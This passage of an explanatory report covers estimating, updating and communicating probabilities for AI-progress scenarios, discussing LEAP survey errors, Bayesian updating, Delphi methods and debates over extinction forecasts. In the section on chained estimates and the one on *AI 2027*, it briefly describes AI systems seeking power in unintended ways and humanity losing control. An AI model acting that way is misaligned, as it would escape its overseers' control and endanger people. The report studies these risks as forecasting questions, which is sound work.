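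| Source | What people estimated | When | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Which scenario a panel will choose most often for 2030 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Starting point |
| LEAP, first wave | The share of panellists who will choose each scenario | Mid-2025 | Set aside |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP wave 8 | When most panellists will agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | Set aside |
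| Metaculus, general AI | When one system will pass four kinds of test | March 2026 | Translate or set aside |
| METR | Whether growth in effective compute will triple its pace by 2029 | 2025 | Set aside |
| AI Impacts survey | When machines will be able to do every task or occupation | October 2023 | Set aside |
| Lifland and colleagues | When AI researchers will be preferable to human ones | November 2026 | Later evidence |

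The pilot's 20% and the economists' 14% are estimates of different things. Effective compute could start growing three times as fast without producing a robot that can do a plumber's work, and AI could reach the rapid scenario without that acceleration.

LEAP's first wave looks even more relevant, because it used the same three scenarios. On average, its experts expected about 22% of panellists to choose rapid. That expected share is compatible with any probability from 0% to about 67% that rapid comes first. The probability would be zero if the experts were sure that the panel would split 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. It could be no higher than about 67%, because a scenario needs at least a third of the votes to come first among three.

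### Why an AGI date can't be read across

Forecasts that mention AGI may concern different stages of its development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the first existence of a capability, its widespread use, and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took another two to four decades. The scenarios in this example concern the first stage, so an analyst can't take their probabilities from a forecast of growth or employment.

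Definitions also differ within the first stage. The median answers to LEAP's question about AGI imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and so a smaller chance by 2030. This doesn't show that the rapid scenario is very unlikely, because LEAP's AGI must meet its standard in every primarily non-physical occupation, while a world counts as rapid if it is closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one. In other ways LEAP's AGI is easier to reach, since it needs no robots and can cost five times as much as human labour.

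An analyst who wants to use a forecast about a different event can translate it with the formula

P(rapid) = P(A) × P(rapid if A) + P(not A) × P(rapid if not A)

where A is the event that the source asked about. Suppose there is a 35% chance that an AI system will meet Metaculus's criteria for general AI by the end of 2030. If the rapid scenario has a 35% chance when that happens and 3% when it doesn't, its overall probability is about 14%. If the first of those two chances is 70%, the answer is about 26%. The analyst has to supply both, and a guess about one of them has nearly doubled the result. When the survey already contains a direct answer, the translation adds little except a rough check.

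FutureSearch compared several well-known forecasters' dates for the arrival of AGI, defining AGI for all of them as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch concedes that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The comparison is therefore better for seeing whether each forecaster's date has moved than whose date is earliest. If a forecaster always uses a slightly easier definition, the mismatch affects both their old date and their new one.

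### Mark sources that draw on one another

Before the economists answered, Karger and colleagues showed them preliminary results from LEAP's first wave, which had expected shares of 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists then gave the moderate scenario an average probability of 47.4%. The two moderate figures may be close by coincidence, but an analyst can't treat the surveys as independent.

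An analyst can also double-count evidence about progress. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts largely because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Those revised forecasts therefore add little new evidence for an analyst who has already counted METR's estimate.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier AGI dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that this agreement makes the shift a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The paper overstates their independence, since people who trade on prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and new AI systems influence all three.

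### Choose a starting distribution

The economists' averages, 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid, are a good starting point because the economists answered exactly the question in the example. Economists aren't specialists in AI capability, but superforecasters gave rapid 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%, so using either group's figure instead would change the starting probability for rapid by only a few percentage points.

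The date of the survey matters more than the group surveyed. The economists had all answered by the end of February 2026, so their probabilities already reflect the progress they knew about and the progress they expected. The analyst should therefore look for later developments that are more likely in some scenarios than in others. News that AI has improved is not enough to change the probabilities, because AI improves in all three scenarios.

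In a quiz about current AI included in their survey, Karger and colleagues reported that in August 2025 the best system could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes. If that length had kept doubling every seven months, it would now be about 11 hours, but the best systems can finish tasks that take a person about a week. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its set of tasks, but the gap is too large to ignore.

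### Update on the evidence from 2026

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one scenario. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the scenario is true, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. To update, the analyst converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 14% means odds of 14 to 86, or 0.163. Suppose the analyst thinks progress like that of 2026 had a 60% chance in a world heading for the rapid scenario and a 40% chance in any other world. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these chances, 1.5, gives new odds of 0.244 and a probability of about 20%. If the chance in other worlds were only 20%, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise to about 33%.

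The arithmetic is easy, but the analyst has to choose the ratio by judgement, state it and defend it. The case for a high ratio is that progress surprised almost everyone. Todd scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to overtake human researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance before 2029.

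One argument for a lower ratio is that most of the surprises were in software and mathematics, which reveal little about physical work such as plumbing. Fast progress in 2026 could also still lead to a moderate outcome if it slows later. METR's estimate of the speed at Anthropic is uncertain too, since METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. And an analyst who has spent the year reading about AI successes may have missed the failures.

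A ratio of 1.5 still seems hard to defend, mainly because of the slow scenario. AI systems can already complete week-long software tasks about half the time. That is less reliable than the moderate scenario requires, but it is close to that scenario's description of software, with four years to go. AI has also produced a major mathematical proof, whereas the slow scenario has people making nearly all the breakthroughs.

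This suggests giving each scenario its own likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be if that scenario were true. The analyst multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood, then scales the results to add up to 100%, so only the relative sizes of the likelihoods matter. Compared with moderate progress, the analyst in the example judges the evidence half as likely under slow progress and twice as likely under rapid progress.

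| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Relative likelihood of the evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | |
| Product | 19.3 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 94.7 |
| New probability | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |

For the rapid scenario, this has the same effect as a single ratio of about 2.6. The slow scenario loses almost half its probability, which a single ratio for rapid against everything else would not have shown.

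An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent once the scenario is known. Forecasts based on METR's estimate are not independent of it. If the estimate and the forecasts each received a ratio of 2, the probability of the rapid scenario would rise from 14% to 39%. If they were counted as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, it would rise to 25%.

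An analyst is better off asking experts about likelihood ratios before the evidence arrives, when nobody knows which answer will suit them. If an expert gives a scenario 10% and would raise it to 20% after a particular test result, the implied likelihood ratio is 2.25. If that result comes in, the analyst can apply the ratio without imagining how surprising the result would have seemed beforehand.

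### Vary the assumptions

The table shows the probability of rapid progress for different starting points and ratios. The lowest and highest starting points are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the economists' answers.

| Starting probability | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 14% | 20% | 33% | 49% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 60% |

Replacing the economists' estimates with the superforecasters' would lower the middle row by only two or three points. Doubling the ratio would raise it by 13 points or more, so the analyst should spend more time on the ratio than on choosing between those groups.

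The calculation also works backwards. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance must either reject the 14% starting point or believe that the evidence was about six times as likely under rapid progress as otherwise. Colleagues can then ask which it is, and why.

Some estimates based on the scenarios change much less than the probabilities do. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the cybercrime losses that would be reported to the FBI in 2031. The median prediction was $46 billion after slow AI progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. If we assume the midpoint, $58 billion, for moderate progress, the weighted average is about $55 billion with the starting probabilities and $59 billion with the updated ones. These averages are approximate because they treat medians as means. Someone planning for cybercrime therefore doesn't need to spend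 long debating whether rapid progress has a 14% or a 30% chance.

### Multiplying through a chain of steps

When no survey covers an outcome, an analyst can break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

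| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems with advanced skills that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
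| This grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Increasing each of the first five probabilities by only about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74%, is enough to double the product.

Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biases the result downwards. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each additional step lowers the total. If six steps each have a true probability of 97%, the product is 83%, but an analyst who cautiously writes 90% for each gets 53%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples was an August 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have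 to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the later chances should have been well above even.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, a catastrophe might happen even if one of the steps Carlsmith lists didn't.

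These are mistakes in using the method, and multiplication itself is still correct. If an outcome really does need six things to happen, its probability is the product of the six conditional probabilities, however small. The bias can also make a catastrophe look too likely. If an analyst lists six things that must go right to avoid one and gives each 90%, the chance of safety is only 53%. The analyst can therefore check the estimate by building a chain for the opposite outcome as well. If the two results add up to much more or less than 100%, at least one of the chains is wrong. The analyst can also merge steps and see whether the answer changes.

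An analyst can check the 30% in the main example by multiplying a short chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does most AI research by the end of 2028. If it does, there is an 80% chance that its intellectual work reaches the level of the rapid scenario by the end of 2030. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that robots are good enough for the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The product is 24%. If the first step doesn't happen, there is still a 10% chance of rapid progress, which adds 5 points for a total of 29%. The analyst chose all of these numbers, so their agreement with the 30% shows only that the analyst's views are consistent.

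### Estimating in a group

Several people can estimate the ratios together, but in an ordinary meeting whoever is senior or speaks first tends to have too much influence. The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the participants apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or more rounds. In an early experiment by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end.

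Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since people may move towards the majority. The evidence on accuracy is fairly good, though. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than a simple pool of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about experts forecasting AI.

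The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows more conversation. Participants research the question and make a private estimate, including the lowest and highest values they find plausible. They then see one another's answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who makes sure they all understand the question the same way. Finally, each participant makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates without asking the group to agree.

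In a 2018 study, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol by asking 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 physical and biological outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than the individual ones, and discussion and revision improved both. However, these were short-run questions with clear answers. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had a similar format, but it barely changed either side's views about AI.

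Some scenario teams borrow only part of these methods. The Centre for Future Generations describes its consultation as inspired by Delphi. It asked 20 experts for written comments and held online discussions, and it excluded people with direct ties to industry. A consultation like this can reveal gaps in a scenario, but the centre didn't collect rounds of numerical estimates.

In the main example, five colleagues could each write down a ratio for the evidence from 2026. Suppose they write 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, which would put the probability of rapid progress anywhere from 16% to 57%. During the discussion, the person who wrote 8 explains that AI researchers could soon speed up robotics, and the person who wrote 1.2 replies that factories take years to build. The group's second answers are 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 5, which narrow the range to 20% to 45%. The geometric mean, which suits ratios because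 the analyst will multiply by them, is about 2.4 in the first round and 2.5 in the second. Both give a probability between 28% and 29%.

The discussion has hardly changed the group's answer, but the colleagues now know that they disagree about how quickly progress in software will spread to robots. This would have been harder to see if each had stated only a final probability, because some of the differences between their numbers would have come from their starting points.

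### Record the reasons and what would change them

The analyst should finish with a short, dated record so that someone else can repeat the calculation. In the example, the record would include the exact question, the economists' 39/47/14, the relative likelihoods of 0.5, 1 and 2 with the reasons for them, the resulting 20/50/30, and the range in the table of assumptions. It would also list the sources the analyst set aside, so that a colleague can disagree with that choice.

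Scenario probabilities need a date because the evidence behind them goes out of date quickly. The Centre for Future Generations stopped adding new material to its scenarios in April 2025 and warned that even one or two months could substantially change the projected path of AI.

The analyst should also record what would change the probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be met soon, but it should specify a success rate, because a system that finishes such projects half the time is very different from one that almost never fails.

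For robots, the analyst can borrow a test from Karger and colleagues. A household robot on sale to the public must do at least four of five chores as well as a typical person, succeeding more than 99% of the time. The chores are handling the dishwasher, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. If a robot passed by the end of 2027, the analyst might raise the rapid scenario from 30% to 50%. If none had come close by the end of 2029, the analyst might cut it to 15%. The list needs triggers in both directions because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out.

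## What goes wrong when scenario probabilities are presented as forecasts?

People who quote a scenario probability usually leave out the exact question, the reasons and the date. Readers then see only a percentage and take it for a forecast. In one well-documented case, the percentage wasn't a probability at all.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panellists to predict a vote. At the end of 2030, the panel will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress up to then, and each panellist estimated what percentage would choose each one. The experts' average estimate for rapid was 23%. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they instead wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement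 also left out the closest-match wording and gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticised this in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. A predicted vote share is different from a probability of winning. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 70% or 90% sure that the candidate will win.

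The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the numbers in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance but doesn't expect the panel to judge it perfectly. If progress is rapid, this person expects 49 of 57 panellists to say so. If it isn't, they expect 11 to choose rapid anyway. Weighting the two numbers by their probabilities gives 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 panellists, which is 35% of the panel. (titotal also gives the second number as 13, which would make the answer 37%.)

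The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalises the squared error, which rewards people for stating the average. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the panellist should name the more likely of the two results, 11 people, or about 20%. The table shows how the same belief gives different answers. The second row assumes that "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't.

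| What the panellist estimates | Best answer |
|---|---|
| The probability of rapid progress | 23% |
| The probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice | 36% |
| The share who will choose "rapid", with squared errors penalised | 35% |
| The same share, with the size of the error penalised | 20% |

The published 23% was an answer to the question in the third row. On titotal's assumptions, someone who gave that answer would put the chance of rapid progress at only about 6%. The answer would equal their own probability if they were sure the panel would be unanimous and right.

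Many panellists may have answered a different question from the one they were asked. The three scenario descriptions made the question more than three pages long, and it didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted that he had misread it. He had told Bouchard to take AGI by 2030 more seriously because of the result, but largely withdrew that advice once he understood the mistake.

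In February 2026, LEAP panellists gave probabilities for the same three scenarios. The median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%, the same as in the first wave. Many panellists may have already given their own probability in the first wave, which would make the original 23% roughly right by accident. Or their views may have changed between the two surveys.

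### The institute's defence and correction

The critics asked why the institute hadn't just requested the probability of rapid progress. Its researchers replied that they wanted answers they could score. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote gives a definite result. Ezra Karger added that the panel's verdict deserves more trust than any one member's. Even a stubborn panellist who would say "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for getting it right.

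These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but the answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. One panellist may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and that everyone will recognise it. Another may think panellists will answer at random. As titotal points out, both could answer 50%, so we can't distinguish their views with one question. titotal suggests asking people for their own probability first and then for a prediction about the panel, so that the institute learns what they believe and can also score them.

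Karger also objected that the critics focused on one question out of 18, when each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report. But few of the other questions were about AI progress in general, and the institute had featured this result in its announcement, so people were likely to quote it.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both documents by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario fits best. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the corrected wording in a summary that month, but AIGazine reported "23% odds" of rapid progress, and at least one reposted copy of the report still has the old sentence. The institute worded its spring 2026 question about AGI more clearly, asking for the probability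 that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists.

### Was the slow scenario too fast?

Bouchard's original complaint was that anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose from the same three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of day-long freelance software jobs, plan and book a family holiday, and produce a three-minute song as good as a major record label's. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help. Bouchard considered this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000.

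Murphy and colleagues had described the slow scenario very differently, as a plateau close to current capabilities. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, told Bouchard that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. He added that panellists were choosing the best match, so a complete stall would count as slow. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and perhaps the answers more careless. Other questions in the survey allowed for very small effects.

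Software has advanced faster than Bouchard's estimate suggested. The best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, four years before the scenario's deadline. Robots are less certain to meet that deadline. When Bouchard checked in December 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, although that question had stricter conditions.

Bouchard's point about survey design holds up better. People may treat the middle option as normal and the first as the minimum to expect, whatever the descriptions contain. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, doubted that this had much effect. The experts had predicted that slow would get only 28% of the votes, so most of them evidently didn't see it as a very high bar. Bouchard replied that if nearly all the votes had gone to slow, people could have cited that as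 evidence against an effect too.

The institute could settle this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI progress stalls. The new option should take votes only from the slow scenario, because a world that best matches the rapid description would still match it best. If the predicted share for rapid were lower in that half, the difference would measure how much the list of options had affected the answers.

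### How one number pulls the next

In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. This anchoring effect occurred even though the spin of a wheel is no evidence about the United Nations.

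A published AI forecast may contain real information, so a reader who adjusts their own estimate towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The danger is that readers will also adjust towards a number that contains no information, without noticing the change.

The way a question is asked can greatly change the probability people give. In a survey of the public that Bouchard cites, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more.

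Either figure would be hard to defend as what the public really believes. Somebody who writes 5% may only mean "unlikely but possible", and somebody who has just read about lightning may be looking for a number that sounds rarer. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers also asked for percentages and produced a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. Researchers may be better with small probabilities than the public, but this result is a reason to test them with both formats. The problem is probably much smaller for a scenario near 20%, because most people understand "1 in 5" and wouldn't compare it with lightning.

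In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the earlier estimates listed in the background material may have influenced participants' answers. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the most pessimistic answer they could respectably give. The AI experts finished with a median of 3%, so they didn't simply copy the most common estimate on the list, 5%. But everyone had access to the list, so there was no comparison group that could be used to measure its influence.

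The economists in the 2026 study of AI's economic effects had also seen LEAP's predicted vote shares before answering. Their average for rapid progress was well below LEAP's figure, but it might have been even lower if they hadn't seen that figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about tournaments that reward people for predicting one another's answers. Once the organisers publish a median, everyone in the next tournament knows where the others are likely to start. The old median becomes what game theorists call a focal point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. Even a forecaster who is immune to anchoring could have a financial reason to stay close to the old median.

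A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. If everyone in a second tournament reported a number halfway between their own view and the published median of 3%, someone who believed 0.25% would report about 1.6%, and someone who believed 12% would report 7.5%. The ratio of the higher estimate to the lower one would fall from 48 to less than 5. An analyst might conclude that the experts were converging on the truth, even though they had no new information about the risk.

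### A story with a year in its title

Readers can misunderstand *AI 2027* in a different way. It tells its story month by month, which makes it easy to picture, and people tend to overestimate the probability of a sequence of events they have imagined. Many readers also took the year in the title as the date by which its authors expected superhuman AI, much as people took a high-emissions climate pathway for the expected future. But the story has two incompatible endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people slow down and keep control.

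AI 2027 came out in April 2025, when its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but not their median. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had previously given 2027 as his median, but he had moved it to 2028 by the time of publication. In November 2025 he said his estimate was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. This looked like a three-year retreat to anyone who had read the title as a forecast, although his median had moved by about two years since publication.

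A median can move later even when a forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Take the earlier example of a forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance and has a median at the end of 2030, and suppose they give 2031 a 9% chance. If 2027 passes without the event and they learn nothing else, they scale the remaining 85% up to 100%, which moves the median to late 2031. Newspapers could report a delay of almost a year, even though the shift follows from the original probabilities.

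The single year in the title also hides how uncertain the authors are. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His co-author Eli Lifland's range ran from 2028 to 2165.

Lifland and colleagues have since moved their dates earlier, and now expect AI to overtake human researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is a different milestone from AGI or superintelligence, so the three sets of dates don't form a single series. Still, anyone who dismissed the scenario at the end of 2025 because its authors had "pushed back" their forecast drew too strong a conclusion. An accurate date wouldn't confirm the whole story, because AI could overtake human researchers in 2027 without any of the espionage or government decisions that *AI 2027* describes.

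### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on probability estimates for extinction caused by AI, even if everyone understands what the numbers mean. They object to using such estimates to justify public policy, where a figure of 10% over a few decades would make AI a top priority. They don't object to researchers or companies making these forecasts.

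Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the state wants to stop companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, it has to justify the loss to the people who would have benefited. An expert estimate of a 3% risk doesn't justify it unless the experts can explain the basis for that number. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to do so, and that all three fail.

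One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. A car insurer can look at accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

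The second way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from a giant asteroid that nobody has seen because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by estimating how much computing power an AI would need to match a human brain. Even if they are right about the brain, their estimates don't cover whether people would lose control of the AI.

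The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the 2022 tournament the best exercise of its kind, yet its participants disagreed widely. The top quarter of AI experts' estimates were at least 12%, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters' estimates were close to zero, a difference of at least a hundredfold. The participants' written explanations contained the same kinds of speculation that other people offer. A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because ordinary scoring can't show whether someone overestimates tiny risks.

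Policymakers may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate of AI catastrophe as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

### Hickman's reply

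Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people who avoid giving numbers are still making judgements about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers will interpret "negligible" in very different ways. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

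Hickman also argues that watching a forecast change is useful. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The figure was 45% on 28 January and rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that probabilities can help with an event that has few close precedents. It is much weaker evidence that they can help with extinction, because forecasters could update on troop movements every week and the question was settled within three months.

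Hickman shows how numbers can clarify a disagreement by imagining two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. Both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

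Only the second person's numbers are consistent. For the first person, a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a risk of one in a thousand already gives one in 100,000, ten times the total risk they started with. They must either accept a higher overall risk or react less strongly to the attack. The mistake supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the first person had only called the risk "negligible" and promised to become "more concerned".

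But finding a contradiction doesn't show which number to change. The first person could make the estimates consistent by raising the overall risk to one in 100,000 or by reacting to the attack only a tenth as strongly. Numbers can therefore improve an argument about extinction without giving a government a reliable probability to act on. Hickman partly accepts this and suggests that policymakers will learn more from the warning signs forecasters identify than from the exact spread of their estimates.

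### Uncertainty cuts both ways

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a simpler objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse. The essay recommends policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

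Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote, where they say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, while those who oppose the restrictions don't have the same burden. This is a reasonable principle for a ban, but it applies less clearly to research funding or emergency planning, which restrict hardly anyone. Governments also have to choose whether to act, and one that rejects a precaution because of its cost is relying on an unstated estimate that the risk is too low to justify the cost, though that estimate may be right.

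Another reader pointed out that extinction probabilities don't make clear what they assume people will do. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth and are certain that a space mission would deflect it. The probability of disaster is close to zero only because someone will launch the mission, so it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the risk is low. Similarly, a forecaster may give human extinction from AI a 1% chance because they expect governments and companies to take precautions. A minister who reads the 1% as the risk without precautions could decide not to take them.

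We can ask what would happen if nobody acted to stop an asteroid. That question is harder to ask about AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. A government would do better to ask for two conditional forecasts, one with a specific policy and one without it. Both would still be guesses, but the difference between them would estimate the policy's effect, which is what the government needs to know.

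### Which objections apply to a 20% scenario?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are much weaker against an ordinary scenario, such as rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. This scenario also has no close precedent, but forecasters can compare it with years of measured progress on software tasks and with the speed of earlier advances in robotics. Part of the estimate remains a guess, because no theory predicts when a robot will be able to fix the plumbing in any home. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree.

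People also disagree much less about scenarios such as rapid progress than about extinction. In the middle half of the economists' estimates for rapid progress, the highest figure was less than three times the lowest, compared with 48 times for AI experts' estimates of extinction. Forecasters can also at least be scored on rapid progress, because it will either have happened by 2031 or not.

Two of the objections apply only to extinction and similar disasters. One is that scoring can't detect when a tiny risk has been exaggerated, which matters little when the probability is near 20%. The other is that multiplying a tiny probability by an almost unlimited loss can make even a one-in-a-million chance seem to justify any policy. A scenario about jobs or growth has a limited loss, so a small error in its probability can't have such an extreme effect.

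Unclear outcomes, however, are a worse problem for scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, but warn that a precise question may not measure what people care about. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. A scenario covers far more than an exam and is harder to judge, which is why LEAP needed a vote and ended up with a number that LEAP itself misreported.

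How much public justification a probability needs depends on the policy it supports, whether the probability is 20% or 0.1%. A government that gives rapid progress a 20% chance could reasonably fund voluntary retraining on that basis, since few people would lose much if the estimate were wrong. If it wanted to forbid companies from replacing workers with AI, it would owe them an explanation of where the 20% came from and what would change it.

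## How should the numbers and their uncertainty be expressed?

In 1961, the US military chiefs privately agreed that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their written report, they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2017).

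An analyst who gives a scenario a 30% probability can avoid that misunderstanding by stating the number. They can also give a range, choose a word from a scale with published definitions, or rate the strength of the evidence separately.

### Words with published definitions

The IPCC and the American and British intelligence agencies all tie words for likelihood to percentages. The IPCC's scale is in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). The American scale is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), and the British one is in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

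| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
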